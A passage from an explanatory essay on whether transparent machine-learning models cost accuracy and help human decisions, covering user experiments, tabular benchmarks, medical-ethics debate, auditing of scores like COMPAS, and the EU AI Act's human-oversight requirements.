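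The limit is higher when people know something the model doesn't, as in a broken-leg case. Researchers often can't list such private knowledge, so Guo and colleagues use people's decisions as a substitute for it. If an ideal user does better with the recorded facts and those decisions than with the facts alone, the decisions must contain information that the facts don't.

Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of two earlier experiments shows why their method is worth using before running an experiment. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, which they did poorly without help. Heat maps of the important words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but heat maps of random words raised it by 7, so much of the gain may not have depended on which words were highlighted. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost no useful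 information that people's own decisions didn't already reflect, and they changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted that failure before anyone ran the experiment.

A lack of room for improvement can't explain the apartment results. The two-feature model was off by about \$178,000 on ordinary apartments, and people who used a model were off by at least \$232,000. An ideal user could do at least as well as someone who copied the model, so people could have reduced their error by \$54,000 or more. The transparent displays produced almost none of that improvement. In the bike experiment, people who could adjust the forecasts freely but hadn't seen the curves were off by 103 bikes, and they could have reduced that error by at least 20 bikes.

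### How accurate are transparent models?

Researchers compare many kinds of model on the same datasets to find out whether a hospital gives up accuracy when it chooses a transparent one, which user studies can't measure. Most of these comparisons use tabular data, where each row is a case and each column is a feature.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and others, repeats the claim that transparent models generally lose no accuracy. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) supports this claim with a comparison of seven additive models and seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 runs, it found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is a larger benchmark, with 216 datasets, but it compares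 16 transparent methods only with one another, so it can't show that they match opaque ones. It does show that the choice of transparent method matters. Additive models with flexible curves and methods that search for a formula were usually best at predicting numbers, while no method consistently led on yes-or-no outcomes.

The simplest models can predict worse than more complex ones on most datasets. *TabArena* (2025), a continually updated benchmark, rates models by how often they beat one another, using the Elo scale from chess. The best linear model scored 919, while LightGBM, which adds up many decision trees, scored 1,532. By the usual Elo formula, LightGBM would beat the linear model on about 97% of datasets. The ratings don't show how large those wins would be, and they could be small.

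Opaque models have also improved since Rudin wrote. Some are now neural networks that learn from many tables in advance and can then make predictions from a new one. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), one such network averaged 0.854 on 49 datasets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost, which combines many trees. But *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) puts the typical gain over well-tuned trees at less than one percentage point. Even so, a transparent model that matched the best opaque one in 2018 may no longer do so.

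Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, changed the last step of a tabular foundation model so that each prediction is a visible weighted average of past outcomes. The modified model performed about as well as the unmodified ones on 55 datasets. A user can see which past cases counted and how much, but the model is only partly transparent, like a concept bottleneck model, because an opaque network still computes which cases are similar.

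A comparison by Koike (2026), in *BAM*, shows how much the disadvantage of using a transparent model depends on the data and on the model's form. All four models in the table are additive.

| Model | Bike rentals, typical error | Diabetes, ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 141.9 | 0.825 |
| One free curve per feature | 99.8 | 0.829 |
| Fifteen simple terms, each for up to two features | 66.0 | 0.824 |
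| Free curves plus free terms for pairs of features | 49.4 | 0.831 |

A hospital would lose almost no accuracy by choosing plain logistic regression for the diabetes data, but on the bike data the simplest model's error is nearly three times that of the most elaborate one. Terms for pairs of features reduce the error on the bike data because the effect of the hour depends on whether people are going to work.

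Koike argues that the free pair terms in the most accurate model are so irregular that practitioners can't interpret them or check them against what they know. If that is right, two of Rudin's premises are in tension. The most accurate transparent models are often elaborate, but seeing the apartment model's weights helped people guess its output only when it had two features. Evidence that an additive model with dozens of curves is as accurate as an opaque one therefore doesn't show that a model a nurse can use will be as accurate. Koike attempts a compromise with fifteen simple terms, but nobody tested whether people could read them.

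*Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (Zhang, 2025) measures how much profit a shop loses by choosing who gets a promotion with a rule that fits in one sentence. Such a rule might send the promotion only to people in Chicago who have bought nothing for a month. The data came from an experiment with 176,961 households, in which the shop mailed \$10-off promotions to a random selection. The best rule with three conditions earned 23 cents (7.5%) less per customer than the best opaque policy, but 38 cents more than sending the promotion to everyone. Fitting the short rule directly to the data also earned more than simplifying the opaque policy afterwards, which supports Rudin's preference for building a transparent model from the start.

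These results don't give a general answer, but Rudin's proposals don't depend on one. The stricter law would apply only where someone had found an equally accurate transparent model, and the weaker law would require organisations to look for such a model. A hospital could then see whether its own problem was more like the diabetes example or the bike example.

### Less accurate models that doctors understand

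When an opaque model is more accurate, some philosophers think a hospital should use it. Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that a blanket preference for accuracy may also be a lethal prejudice.

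Hatherley and colleagues argue that a model helps patients only through what doctors do with it. An opaque model that is accurate on test data doesn't help patients if doctors ignore or misread it. They also cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted an AI system only to point out suspicious regions, which they would then judge themselves. For such users, knowing why the system picked a region could matter more than how often it is right.

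This is possible in principle, and simple arithmetic shows what it requires. Suppose doctors alone are right in 80% of cases, a transparent model in 87% and an opaque one in 90%. If doctors follow a model in some share of cases, chosen without regard to whether it is right, the benefit is:

benefit = share of cases in which doctors follow the model × the model's advantage over doctors

The transparent model's advantage is 7 percentage points and the opaque model's is 10, so the transparent model does more good only if doctors follow it more than about 1.4 times as often. If they follow the opaque model in half of cases, they would have to follow the transparent one in more than 71%.

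Hatherley and colleagues cite research suggesting that algorithm aversion is more common when people find an algorithm opaque. But the experiments in which people chose or followed a transparent model give little reason to expect an increase in use of that size. In the bike experiment, people who had seen the curves chose the model 1.06 times as often as people who hadn't, and the data are consistent with a true ratio between about 0.8 and 1.3. At Tapestry, staff followed the opaque model more often than the readable average. Letting people change each bike forecast by up to 50 bikes raised use by a factor of about 1.4. A hospital can give doctors that kind of control over an opaque model too.

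Transparency could also make up for lower accuracy by helping doctors better judge which outputs to reject. The formula ignores this possibility because it assumes that doctors follow the model in typical cases. The best evidence for this benefit is that people who read a model's concepts resisted its mistakes about emails, but the apartment experiments suggest the opposite. Nobody has shown the benefit in patient care, so a hospital that gives up three points of accuracy for the sake of understanding cannot assume that its doctors will make better decisions. It should compare the decisions they make with each model.

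### Auditors, courts and the people affected

As well as a model's users, inspectors may want to read it to look for discrimination, courts to check whether a score was correct, and defendants to challenge a score. Some benefits of publishing a model can be shown without an experiment. If the formula for a risk score is public, a defence lawyer can recalculate the score and prove that a clerk entered the wrong number of earlier arrests, which nobody outside the company that owns the model could do if the formula were secret.

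Publishing a model's formula would also settle some disputes of fact. ProPublica and its critics could argue over whether COMPAS uses race because neither side could see the formula, and publishing it would give them the answer. Knowing the actual model, they could still disagree about whether a score that uses age and criminal history is fair to groups that the police arrest more often.

Rudin also describes an opaque system that failed during the 2018 California wildfires. Google displayed air-quality ratings from a company called BreezoMeter, whose model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders couldn't find out what had gone wrong. Rudin thinks secrecy also gives a company less reason to be careful, because the company profits from the model while other people are harmed by its mistakes.

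However, the COMPAS case is mainly an argument for disclosure. According to Rudin, the company's documentation suggests that COMPAS would be interpretable if the company published it. A law against secret formulas would be enough in that case, but not for a large neural network, which an inspector could examine in full and still not understand.

Companies sometimes object that people will game a published model. Rudin answers that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, so that a person who raises their credit score also becomes a better borrower. This works less well when a feature only correlates with reliability rather than causing it, such as how long someone has kept the same provider, because people can then raise their score without becoming better borrowers.

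Other benefits to outsiders depend on how people behave, and researchers have tested them much less than benefits to users. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), a position paper mainly about neural networks, argues that researchers should judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible. It adds that a clinician needs reasons that refer to features of the case, while a policymaker needs a summary of how fair the whole system is. By that standard, null results from people pricing apartments are weak evidence about whether auditors benefit. But the claim that auditors benefit needs evidence too, since the data scientists overlooked most of the faults planted in the census data.

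Affected people may also need more than the formula. The EU's Court of Justice has held that handing over an algorithm is not a sufficient explanation, and some Germans who could add up their SCHUFA points still didn't know why a criterion counted. An applicant refused a loan often learns more from being told that \$1,000 less debt would have changed the answer. A lender can work this out for an opaque model too, by rerunning it with a different debt figure. The advantage of a transparent model is that the applicant, or a consumer group, can check the claim without the lender's help.

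Users and outsiders can also be shown different information. A hospital can publish a points score and let a committee inspect every line, while showing its nurses only the result and a list of what the score leaves out. The apartment experiments are evidence against showing people a model's weights while they decide, but not against using a model whose weights anyone can look up.

### The duty of human oversight in European law

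The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of what it calls high-risk systems. These include many AI tools for credit scoring, hiring, school admissions, public benefits and the courts, as well as AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. Forecasts of bike rentals would not normally count. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

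- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system safely

Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

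The Act the EU adopted in 2024 set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second. A lender or hospital therefore needs to check the amended text for the date that applies to it.

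Article 14 does not require a transparent model, so a company can try to meet it with an opaque model, a post-hoc explanation and some training. Using a transparent model does not guarantee compliance either. A hand-written points score may fall outside the Act, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules people have written. A score that a computer has fitted to data may be covered, and its overseers would still have to guard against relying on it too much.

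The apartment experiments suggest that two of these aims can conflict. The people who were best at guessing the two-feature model's output, and so in one sense understood it best, corrected its worst price the least. Specific warnings on unusual apartments helped. A general reminder that people tend to over-rely on computers is much easier to provide and might satisfy the wording about awareness, but the experiments didn't test one. A regulator could ask for stronger evidence by having overseers review cases with known errors, then counting both the errors they catch and the correct outputs they make worse.
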